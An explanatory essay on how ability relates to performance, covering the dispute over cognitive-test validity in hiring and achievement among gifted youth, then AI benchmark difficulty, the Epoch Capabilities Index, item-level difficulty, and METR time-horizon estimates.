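
The figure of 0.51 comes from Schmidt and Hunter and applies to jobs of medium complexity, which make up 62% of American jobs. They give correlations of 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs, 0.56 for complex technical jobs, 0.40 for semi-skilled jobs and 0.23 for unskilled jobs. The data came from more than 32,000 workers who had taken the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests from the US Employment Service. The measure of performance was usually a supervisor's rating.

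These figures include two upward corrections. The first is needed because supervisors often disagree about the same worker, which lowers the correlation. Researchers therefore divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, a step both sides of the later dispute accept. The second correction, for range restriction, is controversial. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, give GATB results with and without corrections. The third column of figures below shows results with only the first correction, using the reliability of 0.60 that Hunter assumed.

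| Job level | Studies | Uncorrected | Corrected for noisy ratings | Corrected for range restriction too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 36 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Complex technical | 17 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Technician and skilled | 151 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Semi-skilled | 201 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Unskilled | 20 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

### The dispute over range restriction

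Suppose a company hires only people with high test scores. The scores of its employees will then cover a narrow range, and the correlation with performance will be lower than it would have been among all the applicants. If u is the spread of scores among employees divided by the spread among applicants, and the company selected on the test itself, the standard correction is

$$r_{\text{applicants}} = \frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1+r^2(1/u^2-1)}}$$

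Hunter put u at 0.67, which raises the 0.41 for professionals to about 0.56. If u is 0.86, the result is only 0.47.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had been using values of u that were too low. About 80% of the studies in these reviews tested people who already had the job, and employers had seldom hired them on the basis of that test, so their scores should vary almost as much as the applicants' scores. But the estimates of u generally came from the other 20%, which tested applicants and whose scores the employer might use to choose between them. Sackett and colleagues dropped the correction where they saw no sound basis for it and estimated a validity of 0.31 for cognitive ability.

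Ones and Viswesvaran reply that the GATB manual records the spread of scores in every study, and that the spread was narrow. Dismissals, promotions or a tendency to move into jobs that suit them, among other things, can leave employees with similar scores, and the correction is needed whatever the cause. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled the workers from all jobs and used the spread of their scores as that of the applicants. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, defend this choice on the grounds that state employment offices used the GATB to guide unemployed people towards jobs of all kinds, so the whole workforce was a reasonable stand-in for the applicants.

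The strongest evidence against Hunter's value is that it doesn't appear in newer data. *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023) applied his method to a later set of GATB studies, which, like the older set, covered about 38,000 people. It reduced the pooled spread by 10%, because applicants for one job vary slightly less than the whole workforce. The applicants' spread was then only 6% larger than the employees', compared with about 50% in Hunter's analysis. Even the older studies give a smaller correction when re-examined. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) returned to the technical reports and found a u of 0.77, which becomes 0.86 with the same 10% reduction. The correlation of 0.51 with supervisors' ratings is therefore probably too high.

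The drop from 0.51 to 0.31 still exaggerates the effect of the correction. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, points out that 0.51 is the figure for jobs of medium complexity, while 0.31 covers jobs of every level. Hunter's average over all jobs was 0.45, so about 0.06 of the drop comes from the change in the jobs covered.

The estimate for this century is lower still. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples with 40,740 people and found an average correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. Based on an early version, Ones and Viswesvaran suspected that the sample contained too many studies designed to promote rival tests. Sackett, a co-author, and his colleagues replied that those studies found correlations similar to the others.

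Critics also find it odd that the correlation should fall while jobs become more complex. Sackett and colleagues suggest that supervisors' ratings now depend more on teamwork and dealing with people, which ability predicts less well. Steel and Fariborzi (2024) give another explanation in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity*. They found that people who apply for the same occupation have become more alike in ability, which they attribute to the spread of higher education and to employers who demand degrees. At the extremes, ability accounted for 42.3% of the variation in performance in the old corrected data and 2.6% in recent data, equivalent to correlations of 0.65 and 0.16.

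If they are right, ability may matter as much as ever for doing the work, but much of its effect now occurs before anyone applies for the job. A low correlation between ability and performance among qualified engineers is little evidence of how well a randomly chosen adult would do as an engineer.

The result also depends heavily on how researchers measure performance. Cucina and Hayes recalculated averages from older data without correcting for range restriction, and found a correlation of 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which people perform parts of the job under observation. Sackett and colleagues note that such tests measure what people can do when they try their hardest, whereas ratings cover months of ordinary effort. Employers may care more about ordinary effort, but hands-on tests seem more relevant to who can solve a given problem, and their correlation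 is fairly close to the older, higher figure. The argument about hiring continues, and several of the critics co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

### Whether the complexity pattern survives

The correlation between ability and job performance rises with job complexity even in the uncorrected GATB data, from 0.13 in unskilled jobs to 0.32 in professional ones, so the disputed correction changes the size of the correlations but did not create the pattern. Salgado and Moscoso found the same pattern in 630 samples, with correlations of 0.32, 0.44 and 0.50 for jobs of low, medium and high complexity. The increase was much smaller for success in training, where the correlations were 0.55, 0.58 and 0.62. Ability seems to help people learn a simple job almost as much as a complex one.

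Two findings suggest that the uncorrected figures understate the pattern. Salgado and Moscoso found that scores covered a narrower range in complex jobs than in simple ones, which would reduce the observed correlation more in complex jobs. Sackett and colleagues report that ratings of managers are less reliable than ratings of other workers (0.46 against 0.61), so measurement error lowers the correlation more in managerial jobs.

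The main weakness is the age and coverage of the data. Salgado and Moscoso's samples date from 1950 to 1985, and Cucina and Hayes estimate that only 4% of the GATB studies covered jobs that required a degree. The pattern is well established between unskilled and skilled work in that period. It is less certain for today's jobs, and these studies provide little evidence about whether it continues from ordinary professional work to the most demanding research.

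### Variation in output

Workers' output also varies more in complex jobs. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) compiled measurements of individual employees' output. The standard deviation was 19% of average output in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. A worker who outproduces 84% of colleagues therefore produces 19% more than average in a low-complexity job and 48% more in a high-complexity one.

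Effort, experience and luck also make output vary, so a larger spread in complex jobs doesn't by itself show that ability matters more there. The spread was considerably larger again in sales, where having a good territory can matter as much as being a good salesperson. To separate the part that goes with ability, the next table multiplies the spreads by the GATB correlations for semi-skilled, skilled and professional jobs, corrected only for noisy ratings. It gives the expected output gap between two workers whose test scores are one standard deviation apart, as a percentage of average output.

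| Job complexity | Spread of output | Correlation | Expected gap | Expected gap if the correlation were 0.22 in every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 0.27 | 5% | 4% |
| Medium | 32% | 0.34 | 11% | 7% |
| High | 48% | 0.41 | 20% | 11% |

The gap in output roughly quadruples from simple to complex jobs. The wider spread of output accounts for a factor of 2.5 and the higher correlation for a factor of 1.5. So even if the correlation did not rise with complexity, the same difference in test scores would still go with a larger difference in output in complex jobs.

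If luck alone caused the extra variation, the expected output gap between more and less able workers would stay the same and the correlation would fall. An increase in the spread from 19% to 48% would reduce a correlation of 0.27 to about 0.11. The observed correlation rises, which is good evidence that the gap is wider in complex jobs.

The exact sizes of the gaps are less certain, because the table combines correlations based on supervisors' ratings with measurements of output. Salgado and Moscoso found lower correlations with production records, 0.21 in simple jobs and 0.39 in jobs of medium complexity. These correlations give gaps of 4% and 12%, close to those in the table. They had no production records for the most complex jobs, where output is also hardest to count.

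### Achievement within the top 1%

One popular view holds that ability stops mattering above a threshold, often placed at an IQ of about 120, and that a scientist's success beyond that point depends on other things, such as persistence and originality. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the top 1% begins at about 135. If the threshold view is right, differences in ability within that group should not affect achievement.

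The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. His team gave gifted children of about 13 the SAT, an exam for college applicants of about 17. Many such children get the top score on ordinary school tests, but their SAT scores still varied. Researchers followed the children for decades and compared the top and bottom quarters of those in the top 1%. The top quarter more often earned doctorates, published scientific papers and obtained patents, although the bottom quarter also did these things much more often than the general public.

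Typical members of those two quarters are about 10 IQ points apart, even though both are within the top 1%. On a bell curve, the bottom quarter of the top 1% covers IQs from about 135 to 136.5, while the top quarter starts at 142 and has no upper limit.

A simple model with no threshold shows how much such a lead could matter. It assumes that achievement, like ability, follows a bell curve and that the two have a correlation of 0.5. A level of achievement that 1% of the population reaches would then be reached by 9% of typical members of the bottom quarter and 17% of typical members of the top quarter, a ratio of 1.8. For a level that one person in 10,000 reaches, the rates would be 0.17% and 0.54%, a ratio of 3.1. The ratio grows as the achievement becomes rarer, as it did on harder questions in the item response model, even though each extra IQ point adds the same amount to expected achievement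 at every level of ability.

The children in the study were unusual and the outcomes were mostly scientific, so a threshold could still exist for other people or other outcomes. In 2021, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris looked for a threshold in four long-running studies of nearly 50,000 people in the United States and Britain. They found that higher ability went with better results in most areas of life, and found no point above which it stopped helping.

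Range restriction may partly explain the appeal of the threshold view. Within the top 1%, scores vary only about a third as much as in the whole population. A correlation of 0.50 in the population would shrink to about 0.18 within that group, even if each extra point of ability made as much difference as it does in the whole population. A professor in a department of very able people could therefore see little connection between intelligence and success even if there were no threshold.

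### Other explanations for the achievement gap

People with higher scores at 13 may be more likely to have patents at 40 partly because they get better schooling. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow tested this in 2008 by comparing study participants with the same highest degree. Among those with bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees, the share with a patent or a scientific publication rose with the early SAT score within each group. Degree level therefore can't explain the whole difference, but the top quarter of scorers may still have attended better universities or had better supervisors.

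Interests and opportunity are harder to rule out. A child who loves mathematics will practise it, score higher at 13 and be more likely to choose a career in research. A high score can itself give the child access to advanced courses and to teachers who take an interest. People also enter jobs that fit their ability, as Kulikowski stresses. Engineers have far more chances to patent something than judges do, so patents partly measure which career someone chose.

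Small leads also matter a lot for some outcomes. Suppose two scientists compete for a post that goes to whoever produces the better work. The quality of their work varies with luck, and one scientist's average is higher by half a standard deviation of that variation. The better scientist gets the post 64% of the time, 1.8 times as often as the rival. If the better scientist instead faces 99 rivals, all as good as the first, they win about 3.2% of the time and each rival about 1%, so the same lead makes them more than three times as likely to win as any one rival. Differences in prizes, patents and professorships can therefore be much larger than the differences in the quality of the work behind them.

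## AI benchmark scores on easy and hard questions

Differences between AI models' scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, can also be much larger or smaller than the differences in the models' ability. Two models may be tied on one benchmark and 30 points apart on another. The gap depends largely on how hard the questions are for those models, and researchers have tried to correct for question difficulty by putting models and benchmarks on a common scale.

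### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They fitted a single formula to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the item response formula applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. The score rises steeply once models reach the benchmark's level if the questions are all about equally hard, and more gradually if they range from trivial to nearly impossible.

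OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 have capabilities of 2.28 and 2.51 on the paper's scale, where zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of everyday language understanding. The table shows the formula's results for WinoGrande and three invented benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | o1 scores | o3 scores | Point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 90.7% | 92.5% | 1.8 |
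| Well matched, varied questions | 2.4 | 1 | 47% | 53% | 6 |
| Well matched, similar questions | 2.4 | 5 | 35% | 63% | 28 |
| Far too hard | 4 | 5 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.04 |

The models are the same in every row, but only the third benchmark shows a large gap. Ho and colleagues note that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable.

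Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, five points above GPT-6 Astra, the previous best. A week later Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The published index uses larger numbers than the paper, but its zero is just as arbitrary, so a model scoring 174 can't be called 3% more capable than one scoring 169. It is better to compare the lead with the rate of progress. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress.

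As with contest ratings, a single number doesn't show what each model is good at. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, the scores show that it is too hard for them but not by how much, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates its difficulty.

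### Uneven difficulty within a benchmark

The index treats each benchmark as one block of questions. Sun and colleagues examined the individual questions in 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and other fields. For most benchmarks, they ran 12 models of very different sizes several times on every question and estimated each question's difficulty with an item response model. They put the easiest question in each benchmark at 0 and the hardest at 1, then calculated how far the questions would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks, this distance was at least 0.1. The most uneven were ScienceQA (0.18), the mathematics test MATH-500 (0.16) and the coding test MBPP+ (0.16).

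A benchmark made up mostly of easy questions can shrink a model's lead, as in the item response model, but it can reverse the lead only if the other model is better on easy questions. Suppose model A gets 92% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, while model B gets 96% and 40%. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, A scores 71% and B scores 68%. If four fifths of the questions are easy, B leads with 84.8% to A's 83.6%.

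Sun and colleagues prove that this distortion can shift the average gap between two models by at most the benchmark's unevenness multiplied by the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. On MATH-500, if the gap never changes by more than 4 points per tenth of the difficulty scale, the shift is at most 6.6 points. A model that would lead by 10 points on a test with evenly spread difficulty would therefore still lead on MATH-500.

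Evening out the difficulty of a benchmark's questions changes some models' rankings. Sun and colleagues compared the ranking of models on each of eight mathematics benchmarks with their ranking on the other seven combined. For Minerva-Math, the rank correlation was only 0.60. Keeping a subset of its questions with evenly spread difficulties raised the correlation to 0.79, while random subsets of the same size gave 0.65 on average. Across all eight benchmarks, the correlation rose less, from 0.89 to 0.93.

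Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread of difficulty only when the user has no particular mix in mind. A company that wants a model for routine questions should test it on routine questions. Their scale is also sensitive to its end points, so one exceptionally hard question stretches it and makes all the others look crowded together.

Some benchmarks have no questions in part of the difficulty range. In 8 of the 25, the widest gap covered at least a tenth of the scale, and in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 questions, it covered 18%. Sun and colleagues further trained three models to improve within such a gap, one for each of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 contests. They found no significant gain on the original 30 questions for any model, but detected a gain for all three after adding one question of the missing difficulty. The averages imply that success on the added question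 alone rose by 72, 84 and 100 percentage points, the last from 0 correct answers in 32 attempts to 32. The training had probably covered something very close to the added question, so the experiment shows that a benchmark can miss real progress, but not that this is common.

The same data can help show whether harder questions separate strong and weak reasoners more sharply, which the mathematical models left open. Sun and colleagues tried letting each question have its own discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong from weak. By a standard criterion, the better fit justified the added complexity on only 4 of the 25 benchmarks, all of them mathematics tests. This supports the simpler statistical model, in which the odds ratio between two AI models is the same at every difficulty. The support is weak because results from a dozen AI models provide little information about any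 one question's discrimination.

The stronger model also doesn't win on every question. When two models were compared on a single question, the one with the lower overall score did better 25% of the time on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, and 4% of the time on the 2024 AIME. Chance explains part of this difference, because each model had only four attempts per question on GPQA Diamond but 32 on the AIME.

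### Difficulty measured in bits

One sequence-completion test is based on Hernández-Orallo's difficulty scale, which rates a problem by its solution rather than by who fails it. Each item gives the beginning of a sequence, and the model must supply the next five terms. For example, H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N lists the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols, in order. The test excludes a sequence if another rule of similar length also fits the given terms but predicts different ones to follow.

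A sequence's difficulty, in bits, is the sum of two numbers measured with a small language model, Qwen3-14B. For the first, a program that already has the rule searches for the most probable hint that lets the model continue the sequence correctly. The less probable the hint's words are under the model after it has seen the sequence, the more bits the hint adds, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits. The second number is the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the working, so a sequence that needs no hint but takes 1,000 tokens has a difficulty of about 10 bits.

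The final test has 51 sequences with difficulties from 8 to 380 bits, and twelve models attempted every sequence three times. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. Hernández-Orallo fitted a curve to each model's results. On these curves, Sol's success rate falls to two thirds at 129 bits and one third at 190 bits, while Haiku's falls to the same levels at 69 and 105 bits.

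| Difficulty | Sol succeeds | Haiku succeeds | Point gap | Success ratio | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 91% | 74% | 17 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 120 bits | 71% | 22% | 49 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| 200 bits | 28% | 1% | 27 | 22 | 1.4 | 31 |

Both models usually succeed at 60 bits, only Sol usually succeeds at 120, and both usually fail at 200. The gap in percentage points widens and then narrows, as the item response model predicts. The simplest version of that model does not predict the ninefold rise in the odds ratio, but the fitting method may be partly responsible for it. Hernández-Orallo anchored every curve near 100% at zero bits, which tends to make a weaker model's curve steeper because it has to fall from the same height over fewer bits.

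Only 10 sequences are above 190 bits. Sol answered correctly on 27% of its attempts at these and solved two of the ten on most attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the share it can solve runs from 3% to 56%, so Sol might be able to solve more than half of such sequences. The evidence for Haiku's failures is stronger. Haiku and three other weaker models each have at least 20 sequences beyond the point where the fitted success rate drops below one third, and for all four the confidence interval stays below one third.

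Difficulty in bits had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success across the 51 sequences. The number of characters in the first written description of each rule had a correlation of −0.68, so the elaborate measure is only somewhat better than a crude one. The difficulty of individual sequences also depended heavily on the model used to measure it. One sequence measured 11 bits with Qwen3-14B and 84 with Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, while another measured 130 and 49. Changing the measuring model hardly affected the ranking of the tested models, however, and their abilities had a correlation of 0.87 with the Epoch index among the ten models that appear on both. The measure therefore seems more reliable for comparing models than for estimating the difficulty of a particular sequence.

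### Gaps between labelled difficulty levels

Most benchmarks use a less careful measure of difficulty, with questions sorted into a few levels. How the gap between models' scores changes from one level to the next depends on how the questions were sorted and how close the scores are to 0% or 100%.

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents 150 templates for engineering exam problems, which experts rated as easy, intermediate or advanced. The revised version tests 11 models on 15 problems from each template. Every model did worse on advanced problems than on easy ones, by between 0.6 and 18 percentage points. The five strongest models still scored 94% to 98% on advanced problems, so the gap between them and the weaker models was wider there. Their scores are near the maximum, and harder problems lower them only slightly. The trend is uncertain, though, because only the weakest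 model, gpt-oss-20b, had a statistically significant drop on the study's main test.

A stricter scoring rule widens the gap between these models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average accuracy of 98.8% and gpt-oss-20b had 80.8%, a gap of 18 points. If a template counts as solved only when a model gets all 15 of its problems right, the scores are 90% and 31%, a gap of 59 points. If errors were independent, the same average accuracies would give about 83% and 4%, a gap of about 79 points. The actual gap is smaller because the errors cluster in particular templates.

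*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 377 questions about large engineering drawings. It labels a question medium if a limited part of the drawing is enough to answer it, and hard if the answer requires combining information from more of the drawing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.6% on medium questions and 48.5% on hard ones. The table gives its lead over three other models.

| Weaker model | Medium score | Hard score | Point gap, medium | Point gap, hard | Odds ratio, medium | Odds ratio, hard |
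|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47.4% | 34.5% | 9 | 14 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.0% | 22.7% | 31 | 26 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 16.9% | 8.6% | 40 | 40 | 6.4 | 10 |

Because Sol scored near 50% and the others scored lower, the simplest item response model predicts that all three of Sol's leads would narrow slightly on hard questions. Only its lead over Kimi K2.5 did. There were just 166 hard questions, so a change of a few points could be luck, and these results are poor evidence for either widening or narrowing. The difficulty labels may also miss part of what makes a question hard. When Li and colleagues gave four models close-up views of each drawing in addition to the whole sheet, average accuracy rose from 36% to 49%, so some of the failures probably had more to do with making out details in the drawings than with reasoning about them.

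In *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the gap between the two Google models in the table, both with web search, is smallest on the hard questions. The benchmark has 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions, such as which flowers suit a local festival. The researchers tested models from 2025 in 15 configurations. They rated a question easy if 10 to 14 configurations answered it correctly, medium if 5 to 9 did, and hard if at most 4 did.

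| Level | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Point gap | Success ratio | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92.6% | 78.3% | 14 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Medium | 65.7% | 46.7% | 19 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Hard | 18.5% | 12.8% | 6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Sorting the questions by difficulty guarantees part of this pattern. On hard questions, the average success rate across the 15 configurations cannot exceed 27%, which leaves little room for large differences between models' scores.

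The same problem affects a finding about web search, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8 points on hard questions, 6 on medium ones and 2 on easy ones. The hard questions may depend on obscure facts that a model has to look up. But most of the 15 configurations had no web search, so any question that required it would automatically end up among the hard ones.

People and models may find different problems hard, as in programming contests, so human difficulty labels can mislead here too. In *PHYSELITE*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,586 physics problems from the training materials of 15 prize-winning students. They used the problem writers' difficulty labels where these existed, and experts rated the rest from 1 to 7, partly by the length of the solution and the number of tokens a language model used. Solution length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a routine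 problem can have a longer solution than one that depends on an idea hardly anyone has.

A ranking of subjects by how hard people find them can fit a model badly. The students scored highest in optics (57%) and lowest in electricity and magnetism (42%). Grok-4.2, the best of the 18 models, scored lowest in optics (25%) and highest in thermodynamics (35%). The students therefore led it by 32 points in optics but only 16 in thermodynamics. The problems came from the students' own practice materials, which may have given them an unfair advantage overall, but not obviously a larger one in optics.

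The scoring rule even changed which model came first. Grok-4.2 got 33.7% of final answers right, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 28.1%. When Xu and colleagues gave credit for each sound step of the derivation on the same problems, Claude led 49.6% to 47.6%.

### Open-weight and closed models

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the models. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their best models closed. A common worry is that open-weight models match closed ones on familiar tests but fall behind on harder ones. The overall scores on three benchmarks published or revised in 2026 give this worry some support.

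| Benchmark | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Point gap | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngTrace | 98.7% (Claude Sonnet 5) | 98.8% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | about 0 | 1.0 |
| LED-Bench | 52.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 24.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 28 | 2.1 |
| PhysElite | 33.7% (Grok-4.2) | 20.0% (Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B) | 14 | 1.7 |

We can't tell from the tie on EngTrace how the models compare on harder work, because neither had much room to do better. Even the larger closed model GPT-5.4, which scored 99.7% on a subset of the problems, was within DeepSeek's margin of error. But the gap does not keep growing with difficulty, since it is smaller on PhysElite, where scores are lowest, than on LED-Bench. Both of these benchmarks also rely heavily on images, while EngTrace is all text, so the gap on them might simply reflect open-weight models being worse at reading diagrams.

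Comparing levels within one benchmark removes some of these problems. On LED-Bench, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.5 shrank from 31 points on medium questions to 26 on hard ones. Sol's lead over Qwen3.8-27B, another open-weight model, was about 30 points at both levels, although the ratio of their scores rose from 2.2 to 2.7. Gaps do disappear on questions easy enough for every model to score near 100%, but otherwise there is no consistent sign that open-weight models fall further behind as questions get harder. A fairer test would also use newer models. Kimi K2.5 was the best open-weight model on LED-Bench, but its successor, Kimi K3, which scored 98% on EngTrace, was not tested.

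## AI success on short and long tasks

Researchers can also measure a task's difficulty by timing skilled people on it. This gives a result in minutes or hours rather than a label such as "hard", and the result doesn't depend on which AI models were tested, as an AI failure rate does. METR, a non-profit research organization, uses these times to estimate each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

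### How METR estimates a time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method METR applied to 228 software tasks. About four software engineers typically attempted each task against the clock, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead. Each AI model attempted the tasks several times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

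$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here p is the model's success rate on tasks of length t, α reflects its ability and β is the slope. This is an item response model in which the logarithm of task length measures difficulty. The time horizon is the task length at which p is 50%, which was about 4 minutes for GPT-4.

Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task's length doubles (β ≈ 0.69). The odds then equal the horizon divided by the task's length, so a model with a one-hour horizon has odds of 60 to 1 on a one-minute task. The table compares this model with one that has a ten-hour horizon.

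| Task length | One-hour horizon | Ten-hour horizon | Point gap | Success ratio | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.4% | 99.8% | 1.5 | 1.01 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 91% | 41 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 8 hours | 11% | 56% | 44 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 160 hours | 0.6% | 5.9% | 5 | 9.5 | 1.06 | 10 |

The two models would score almost the same on a test of one-minute tasks, but on a task that takes a person a working day, one succeeds five times as often as the other. The gap between their success rates is largest, at 52 percentage points, on tasks that take a person about three hours.

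The odds ratio stays at 10 only because both models have the same slope. METR's original method gave every model its own slope, which lets the odds ratio grow or shrink with task length. But one slope shared by all 26 models predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of the 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. This suggests that when one AI model leads another, its lead in odds is roughly the same on short and long tasks. However, a shared slope could predict better even if the true slopes differ a little, because one slope is easier to estimate than 26.

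Nguyen and Fithian also dropped the assumption that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

### Horizons in November 2026

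METR first estimated, in March 2025, that horizons were doubling every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They also found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, so the two models in the table could be the best models from two consecutive years.

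Such long horizons are hard to measure. The older collection of tasks had none longer than 30 hours, and solving most of them shows little about where a model would start to fail. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there are few very long tasks and that their human completion times are more often guesses. Properly timing people on fifty 32-hour tasks, with four attempts per task, would take 6,400 hours of skilled work.

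People are also becoming less useful as a standard of comparison, because models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. The work that people still do better tends to lack answers that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't cover such work.

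The choice of curve also affects estimated time horizons, especially at success rates other than 50%. In a March note, METR (2026) explained that results on very easy tasks strongly affect the logistic curve and tend to make it too shallow. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human times and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double and the ratio between any two models stays the same. The ratio would not stay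 the same if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, who would make long tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

### Errors that end a task

Ord tried to explain METR's 2025 data with a model in which the failure rate per minute is constant. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR later estimated the 50% and 80% horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, at about 55 and 20 minutes. With a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of 55 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 18 minutes, which is close to METR's estimate. This is a weak test, though, because it uses only two points on a curve and the 80% horizon depends so much on how METR draws that curve.

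On this account, a model with a one-hour horizon completes each minute's worth of work without a fatal error 98.9% of the time, and a model with a 27-hour horizon does so 99.96% of the time, a difference of about one percentage point.

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea by giving language models the plan and all the knowledge a task required, so that the models only had to carry out the steps. As the chain model predicts, larger models stayed correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because earlier errors led to more. Models that reasoned at length before each answer largely avoided this problem, and Alibaba's Qwen3 was still fairly accurate at turn 100 when reasoning this way. Over a long task, the lead of a model that reasons at length can therefore grow faster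 than you would expect from its advantage on the first step.

Recovery from errors has the opposite effect. METR's time horizons already include it, because an agent that notices a bug and fixes it still counts as successful. So the failure rate in Ord's account is the rate of errors that the agent never repairs. More checking doesn't always lower this rate. *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that asking a model to reconsider can make it change correct answers to wrong ones, so an evaluation should count these changes as well as the corrections.

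Later fits moved away from a constant rate. They used a Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to change with length:

$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

Here h is the 50% horizon. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate implies. Zhao reports that an analyst named Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models. On tasks ten times as long as a model's horizon, a κ of 0.6 gives a success rate of 6% and a κ of 0.9 gives 0.4%, compared with 0.1% for a constant failure rate. By 2026 Ord had concluded that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

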